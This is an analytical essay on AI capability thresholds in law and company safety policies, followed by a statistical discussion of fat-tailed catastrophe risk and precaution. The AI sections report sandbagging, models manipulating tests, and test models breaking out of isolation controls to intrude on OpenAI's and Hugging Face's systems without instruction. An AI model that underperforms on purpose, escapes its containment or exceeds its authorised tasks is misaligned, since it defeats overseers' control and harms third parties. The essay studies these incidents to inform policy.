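The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Running 10,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, this would take about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers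 up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also selects developers by size.

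Laws of this kind can make a company keep its published promises, but California also allows the company to publish weaker ones. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks whatever they have promised. Company documents already reflect some legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incident reports and procedures for changing the framework. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two dangers that are not among the three main areas of OpenAI's voluntary framework.

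### Why size is only a proxy for danger

Developers know roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts, so regulators can use it to decide which models deserve a closer look. But the computing power needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Anthropic uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ after about two years, and two years later it would be far below the European threshold.

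Developers can also add capabilities after the main training run by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, giving it tools, or training a small model on the answers of a large one (*distillation*). A small model trained only on genetic sequences might be more dangerous than a large chatbot trained on very little biology.

Revenue is a worse measure of danger. It shows which companies can afford to write reports and run tests, and exempting small firms saves them unnecessary costs. But a new company could train a very powerful model with investors' money before it had any customers. California would still impose some duties on it, but not the heaviest. Legislators who use these proxies accept some misclassification in return for a rule that officials can apply.

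### Can tests find a dangerous ability in time?

A threshold works only if the company discovers a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it. Failing to find one in testing is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because the testers may not have asked in the right way or often enough. If a hypothetical model gave a usable weapon recipe once in every thousand attempts, testers who tried a hundred times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. Customers who then tried a million times would get about a thousand recipes.

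Anthropic's first policy used a buffer to guard against models becoming dangerous between tests. The tests were meant to raise an alarm while a model still had six times less "effective compute" than a dangerous one would have. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. The company also promised to test again each time effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that only just avoided the alarm would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the dangerous level at the next test.

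The buffer runs out sooner when progress is faster. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, computing power and efficiency each triple every year, for a ninefold annual gain. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI doubled the pace of research, two years of progress would fit into one, the annual gain would be 81-fold, and the buffer would last only five months. Testing every six months would be often enough at the first rate but not at the second.

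Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. When the company finished one round of tests three days late, it responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It thought that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

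Models may also behave differently in tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs worse than it can, among the dangers that OpenAI does not yet know how to test for well. Anthropic expects that AI systems may become better at noticing and manipulating tests.

Companies can partly avoid these problems by adding safeguards when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. This approach makes mistakes less likely to be disastrous, but it costs more, and the company still has to decide how much doubt justifies the safeguards.

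### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The May 2025 version allowed the company to use temporary measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet ready.

The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite resulted from more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

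Anthropic's argument has some force, because the danger remains if only one company stops. If five companies each created a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, for example, one of them stopping would reduce the total chance only from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent. But every company can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, none will stop. The current policy partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic to say when it thinks the absolute risk is high, and by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

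Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has a clear lead over its rivals. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its rivals with similar models can make a strong case that those models are safe. It makes no firm promise about what may be the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and that rival's safeguards are poor or unknown. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

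Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves:

- **Security.** In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the company decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that its main worry was large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that only a few employees could steal a model.
- **New biological weapons.** In 2025 the relevant threshold was whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. Since 26 May 2026 it has been whether a model can replace scarce world-class experts. Two weeks after that change, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed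 the threshold.
- **Automated research.** Anthropic now counts this threshold as crossed if AI can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In July 2026 it added that it would not count AI speeding up research if other factors slowed overall progress by as much.

METR tested this last idea when Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the company's rule counts aggregate ability and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before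 AI began to contribute much. But it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure and baseline.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems, and that a newer model scored 76 per cent in November. The article described Critical, one of OpenAI's risk levels, as the point at which a model was unsafe to release.

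On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model called Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its weights, monitored its reasoning for dangerous plans, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard.

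On 18 August OpenAI announced further measures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, telling reporters that teams could not continue their work until it met the requirements.

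On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, and the general version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November it gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and to help write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI passed its critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers. Other people could do great damage with the same ability, which is a good reason to restrict access while letting some defenders have it.

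OpenAI released the Critical model to the public, without some of its features, less than four weeks after its first warning. The 2025 framework called for development to halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls, and it was rewriting the framework while it judged the model. On a generous reading, OpenAI followed the framework by specifying stronger safeguards before going ahead. But the company chose those safeguards and judged them adequate itself, and it had a strong commercial interest in doing so.

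### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, because filters would have hidden what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

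The incident exposed a gap in the tiers. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards to be ready before release, but this attack came from models still being tested. A laboratory handling an unknown microbe has a similar problem, because it has to contain the microbe before it knows how much containment is needed. Biologists usually start at a stricter level and relax it once the evidence allows. AI companies have mostly done the opposite, adding safeguards as abilities appeared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes isolation during research, safety reviews at each stage and written safety cases, which would bring the company's practice closer to that of biology.

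### Did the thresholds cause the restraint?

AI companies have given up time and money for safety, but often for reasons other than a capability threshold.

| When | Restraint | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out the biological weapons threshold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some Astra work and training | A possible Critical rating, and the Hugging Face attack |
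| September 2026 | OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber features | The Critical rating |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | AI agents had got past its controls |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training a new model by at least six weeks | A decision by its management, with no specific incident |

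People who think the tiers worked can point to the first three rows. Without thresholds, a company might have released Astra with all its features, and its staff would have had no agreed reason to object. Years of testing may also have prepared OpenAI to notice the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, though it concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities. These decisions were costly, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as "a real competitive cost".

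Sceptics can reply that the companies revised their rules just when the rules were about to matter. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a company learns what is wrong with a threshold mostly when a model comes close to it. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their timing. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and narrowed its security standard, and its new threshold for biological weapons looks harder to reach. It also added regular Risk Reports and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. OpenAI's changes mostly tightened safeguards, but it released a model at a level where many people had expected it to release nothing.

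The thresholds seem to have affected how companies released models more than whether they built them. The longest pauses followed incidents or decisions by management. Competition may explain this, but it doesn't make restraint impossible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced it, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

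### Could everyone use the same thresholds?

If competition weakens developers' promises, binding all developers at once may help. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

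Both leading developers have since proposed stronger constraints. On 30 November, Amodei called for a law blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that a law would also bind its rivals. He also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. It wants the first of these to depend on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

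OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that always gives the right piece a one-in-ten chance scores 10. The score depends on how the developer splits the text. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another model splits the word into two pieces and gives each piece a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, although the two models predicted the word equally well.

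InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is therefore a proxy for danger, like computing power, and a model that predicts text very well may still know little about viruses. OpenAI has published its scores over time, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from the company's internal code. It has also left open who would enforce the limits. A regulator that relied on perplexity would need access to each company's models and a common set of texts that no developer had used for training.

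## What does a fat tail do to expected harm?

To set stricter controls on more dangerous technologies, regulators have to estimate the danger. This was easy in the invented example of technologies A, B and C, because each could have only one kind of accident, which always did the same amount of harm. Real hazards can cause accidents of many sizes. To find the expected harm, regulators have to multiply the harm from each possible accident by its probability and add up the results. For some hazards, most of the total comes from events that have never happened.

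### The Pareto law

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

X is the number of deaths in an event, m is the smallest death toll counted, and x is any death toll above m. The larger the tail exponent, a, the more quickly events become rare as their death tolls rise. If a is 2, events with more than 10,000 deaths are a hundredth as common as events with more than 1,000. If a is 1, they are a tenth as common, and if a is 0.5, they are nearly a third as common.

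In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) uses human height to illustrate a power law, the general name for this kind of formula. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

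Grouping events into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000, shows when the average is finite. Going up one band multiplies the deaths per event by 10 and the probability by 10^(−a), so the contribution to expected deaths changes by a factor of 10^(1−a). When a is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the average is am/(a − 1) = 2m. When a is 1, every band adds the same amount, and when a is below 1, each band adds more than the last. The formula has no upper limit on deaths, so in both cases the average is infinite.

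In reality no event can kill more people than there are. A cap at the world's population makes the average finite, but when a is well below 1 the average depends heavily on where the cap lies. Suppose that events kill between 1,000 and 8 billion people and follow the Pareto law in between:

| Tail exponent | Average deaths per event | Chance that an event kills over 100 million | Share of expected deaths from such events |
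|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 360 | 89% |

With an exponent of 0.5, half of all events kill fewer than about 4,000 people, yet the average death toll is 2.8 million. If the world had only 4 billion people, that average would fall to 2 million. With an exponent of 2, the same change in population would not visibly affect the average.

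Bostrom treats five death tolls as about equally likely for a new means of mass killing, from one million people up to everyone alive. This puts even more weight on the largest outcomes. The mean is about 1.8 billion deaths, and the chance of everyone dying supplies 88 per cent of it. Equal odds for every tenfold step correspond to a tail exponent of zero, which means a fatter tail than any of the measured ones described below. Bostrom's odds cover only what one person could do, not how many would try. If the chance of everyone dying were 10 per cent instead of 20, and the other four tolls shared the rest equally, the mean would drop to about 1.05 billion.

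### Why harm can have a fat tail

Fat tails often arise when harm multiplies. Nassim Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even though its death toll has a fat one. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an outbreak begins with one death and grows at a rate r for a time t, so that the toll is e^(rt). Suppose also that growth rates vary from one outbreak to another, following an exponential distribution (a common thin-tailed curve) with average g. Then:

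P(toll > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = e^(−ln x / (gt)) = x^(−1/(gt))

This is a Pareto law with a tail exponent of 1/(gt). If outbreaks run unchecked for twice as long, the exponent halves. In the table above, halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the average toll from 16,000 to 2.8 million.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) describes another way to reach the same result. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, outbreaks stay small. If the average is above one, an outbreak can grow almost without limit. If it is exactly one, outbreak sizes have a tail exponent of 0.5. Corral suggests that large epidemics may stay near this point because people respond to a growing outbreak with measures that push the average back towards one. He admits that the model is highly idealized.

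War deaths can also grow multiplicatively. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tracked yearly battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and such rises were about as common as falls by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the risk of further escalation persisted in wars between states. A model that included escalation reproduced the historical sizes of both kinds of war, while models without it produced too few large wars.

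A virus can do growing harm because it copies itself, whereas a chemical leak weakens as it spreads. Whether a new technology's harm can multiply is therefore a useful clue to how fat its tail is, even before the first accident.

### How fat are the measured tails?

#### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Almost three-quarters of the deaths came from the Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu.

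Because an epidemic cannot kill more than the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled death tolls so that a toll equal to the whole population became infinite. They then fitted a fat-tailed curve to the epidemics above 200,000 deaths and converted the result back. Their estimate implies a tail exponent of about 0.62, but it rests on only about 25 epidemics, and their standard error gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. They concede that more data might move the exponent above 1. On their central estimate, the true average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

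Corral reanalysed the same list and found that a *log-normal* curve, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fits it equally well. The tail of a log-normal can look like a power law over a wide range, but it eventually falls faster, and the average is always finite. The fitted power-law exponent rose from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and over 1 at the highest cut-offs. Log-normal data would produce this kind of rise, whereas a true power law would give roughly the same exponent at each cut-off. The list also has large gaps. Its only epidemic between 750 and 1450 is the Black Death, and Corral names ten Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths that are missing.

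The dispute over whether epidemic deaths follow a power law or a log-normal curve matters less for policy than it first appears. Corral asked how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The historical events give an average of 21 million, the log-normal curve gives about 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives an infinite number unless deaths are capped. He thinks 109 million is an exaggeration, but even with the log-normal curve, extreme epidemics are not a minor part of the problem.

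Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the cap by measuring intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Their data cover 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death counts for 182. The tail exponent was 0.71, and the fit held up when they randomly changed each recorded intensity by up to 50 per cent. The rate at which new epidemics start has varied ninefold, so the danger changes even if the tail stays the same. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would now come about once in 400 years (95 per cent interval 332 to 489), compared with once in 91 years around 1918. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, it would come about once in 127 years.

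#### Wars

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fits a power law to the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The fitted exponent for the probability of each exact size is 1.53, give or take 0.07. The tail exponent, for the probability of exceeding a given size, is one lower, at 0.53. If the pattern continues, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, 16.6 million, is about 43 per cent over a century.

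Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 2,000 years of wars and also found that the true average toll is well above the recorded average. One weakness of all these figures for wars is that the worst past wars did not involve large nuclear arsenals.

#### Terrorism and nuclear accidents

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted several curves to a worldwide database of deadly attacks since 1968, and repeated the fits on random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty. The power-law fit has a tail exponent of about 1.4, so the average number of deaths per attack is finite. On a Pareto curve with that exponent that starts at 10 deaths, attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would account for about a sixth of expected deaths. The attacks of 11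 September 2001 killed almost six times as many people as the next-largest event, but Clauset and Woodard still put the chance of at least one attack of that size since 1968 at between 11 and 35 per cent.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear power accidents. Moderately expensive accidents became rarer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the tail of the costs was very fat, with an exponent of about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for 60 per cent of the total damage. Safety reforms may therefore have reduced ordinary accidents more than the worst ones, so a falling accident count could be falsely reassuring. The exponent is sensitive to what analysts include in the cost of a few disasters, such as evacuation and lost electricity.

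| Hazard | Data | Estimated tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | 0.62 (roughly 0.4 to 1.7) |
| The same epidemics (Corral) | As above | 0.34 to over 1, depending on the cut-off |
| Intensity of epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | 395 epidemics, 1600 to 1945 | 0.71 |
| Battle deaths in wars between states (Clauset) | 95 wars, 1823 to 2003 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
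| Deaths in terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | Deadly attacks since 1968 | About 1.4 |
| Cost of nuclear accidents (Wheatley and colleagues) | Accidents after 1979 | About 0.55 |

Most of the central estimates of the exponent are below 1, where the worst events dominate the average. But the estimates are uncertain enough to change the average greatly. In the earlier example, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 multiplied the average by almost 180, and both values lie within the range for epidemics. None of these studies measures the tail for engineered pathogens or AI systems, which have no comparable record.

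### What can a quiet record show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, the chance of eighty years without one is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.7 per cent. This record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly risks above about 3.7 per cent, or about one catastrophe every 27 years.

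A record of eighty years without a catastrophe is almost useless for telling small risks apart. The chance of such a record is 92 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent if it is 0.001 per cent. Yet for a catastrophe that kills a billion people, the higher risk means a million expected deaths a year and the lower one means 10,000. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

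A record that does contain events can also mislead. If a researcher collects 100 events from the example with an exponent of 0.5, there is a 75 per cent chance that none of them killed more than 100 million people. The sample would then be missing the events that carry 89 per cent of the expected deaths, and the researcher would typically estimate an average of about 300,000 deaths per event when the true figure is 2.8 million. A sample of 100 car crashes does not have this problem, because no single crash can change the average much.

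The long peace since the Second World War shows how hard it is to recognise a real improvement. Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In simulations where the risk of war never changed, 62 per cent produced a stretch at least this peaceful. Clauset calculates that the pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically convincing. Even a short peace rules out very high risks, so *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of prediction methods, goes too far in claiming that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, used the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and found some evidence that wars became less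 deadly after about 1950.

Researchers can partly make up for the shortage of catastrophes by extrapolating from smaller events. In a reply to critics, Clauset and Woodard (2014) argued that the sizes of terrorist attacks follow such a smooth curve that the frequency of minor attacks may indicate the odds of major ones. Extrapolation works only if the same process produces both small and large events. The group that studied nuclear accidents concluded, in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), that the largest accidents were "dragon kings", events bigger than the fat-tailed curve predicts. They think that once a release of radiation passes a certain size, it can run out of control, so small accidents would understate the danger. Limits on growth could instead make small events overstate the danger, as they would for very large civil wars.

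The further we extrapolate, the more the estimate depends on the fitted curve. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would occur once in less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. Such a pandemic would be almost 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most intense event in their data. With an exponent of 0.71, an event 90 times as intense is only about 24 times as rare. No observations support the curve that far out, and a virus that kills so many people might behave differently.

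Extinction raises a further problem, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. They would see a record without extinction whether extinction had been likely or not. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the record as evidence that the risk is low.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the problem of infinite averages to policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people today should pay to guarantee a little extra consumption in a future that might be disastrous. Under certain assumptions, there is no limit to the amount, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

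The theorem has two parts. The first is that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second is that nobody knows how bad things could get. Even if consumption growth follows a thin-tailed bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data, and allowing for every plausible width produces a fat tail. More observations make this tail thinner, but no finite number removes it.

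In a common economic formula, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to somebody whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth, and a million times as much at a thousandth. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these falls are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that the pattern continues. Multiplying each value by its chance gives 0.1, then 1, then 10, and so on. The sum grows without limit, so the expected value of a guaranteed dollar is infinite even though a disaster is very unlikely.

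Weitzman did not mean the infinity literally. He noted that a floor under consumption would make the answer finite, but the answer would then depend on the floor, which nobody knows how to set. He mainly concluded that ordinary cost–benefit analysis can seem more precise than it is when it leaves out the worst outcomes.

The economist William Nordhaus answered in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Those assumptions also imply that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, for example from an asteroid, and people don't behave that way. He added that governments can learn and react. In his climate model, a catastrophe required the climate to be very sensitive,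 the damage to rise very steeply, and governments to do nothing. His point about governments is weaker for a fast-moving hazard such as an engineered virus, which may leave little time to react.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra dollar cannot sensibly be unlimited, and that any limit on it makes the expected value finite, however fat the tail. A thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because a distribution with a fatter tail may put less probability on moderately severe outcomes. Whether it does depends on the limit and on how damage grows.

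Pindyck's correction makes the sum finite, but its size still depends on the limit chosen. With the invented numbers, the sum is about 1.2 if the value of an extra dollar can never exceed 10,000 times its present level, and about 12 if the limit is a million times. Justified spending therefore differs tenfold depending on how much a dollar would be worth in a ruined world, and no market provides evidence of that value.

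Society also faces more than one possible catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Ian Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that projects that are each worthwhile may not all be worthwhile together, because paying for one leaves people poorer when they consider the next. If preventing a pandemic and preventing a nuclear war would each justify giving up 60 per cent of consumption, society could not give up that much for both. A government that assessed each hazard separately, as most regulators do, would not notice the conflict.

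## Can rules stay proportionate when the worst case dominates?

A hidden fat tail can lead regulators to put a technology in the wrong tier. In the earlier worked example, light rules suited technology A, the mildest of the three, because it had a $1 billion accident only about once in ten years. Suppose that A also has an unnoticed 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output. Regulators would then estimate the expected loss at $100 million a year when it is actually $10.1 billion. They are unlikely to discover the error from accident records, because there is a 99.5 per cent chance that fifty years would pass without the larger accident.

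The table keeps the earlier costs and assumes that each measure prevents the same share of large losses as of small ones.

| Control cost plus remaining loss, $ million a year | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules matched to the apparent hazard (A light, B licensed, C strict) | 5,070 | 400 | 700 | 6,170 |
| Strict control of everything | 701 | 610 | 700 | 2,011 |
| Rules matched to the true hazard (A strict, B licensed, C strict) | 701 | 400 | 700 | 1,801 |

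The tiered scheme used to be the cheapest option, but it now costs three times as much as strict control of everything because A is misclassified. Moving A to the top tier makes the tiered scheme the cheapest again, but its advantage over uniform strictness shrinks from $741 million a year to $210 million, and would disappear if B had a hidden tail like A's.

The two mistakes that regulators could make about A have very different costs. Strict control of a harmless A wastes $531 million a year, while light rules on a dangerous A cost an extra $4.4 billion. If regulators think there is a chance q that the hidden tail exists, the expected yearly cost in millions of dollars is:

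- 70 + 5,000q under light rules
- 310 + 1,000q under licensing
- 601 + 100q under strict control

Light rules are cheapest if q is below 6 per cent, licensing if it is between 6 and 32 per cent, and strict control above that. Regulators should therefore move A up a tier even on a suspicion that is probably wrong. But this calculation needs a value for q, and people disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate it.

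### Precaution against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, accepts ordinary cost–benefit analysis where harm stays local and people can recover from it. But where harm could spread through a whole system and cause *ruin*, a loss from which the system cannot recover, the paper would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

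One argument for global preventive control is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the total chance of ruin is about 50 per cent after 7,000 such gambles and 95 per cent after 30,000. These figures assume that the risk stays the same each time. If each gamble carried half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000. The argument is therefore stronger against a steady stream of risks than against a few early ones that people learn to reduce.

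They also treat ruin as infinitely harmful because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. But by that reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin has the same infinite expected harm as a one-in-ten chance, and regulators could not prefer the smaller one. Weitzman's critics made much the same objection to his infinite sums.

Taleb and his co-authors offer a more useful test for sorting hazards. They argue that scientists can often tell whether harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without estimating any probabilities. This amounts to a two-tier regime. Regulators of technology A would ask whether an accident could spread far beyond the site, and they would not accept a good safety record as an answer.

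People can still disagree about how to classify a hazard. Taleb and his co-authors consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited, but they want severe limits on genetically modified organisms because they see a risk of global harm. A critic could reply that some modified crops, such as maize, survive poorly without farmers, so it is hard to see how they would ruin the planet. In such a dispute, demanding near-certainty gives a large advantage to whichever side does not have to prove its case.

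#### Risks on both sides

Strong precaution can also forbid every option at once. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the principle "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing carries risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market may harm the patients it would have cured, and closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and wrongly assume that nature is benign.

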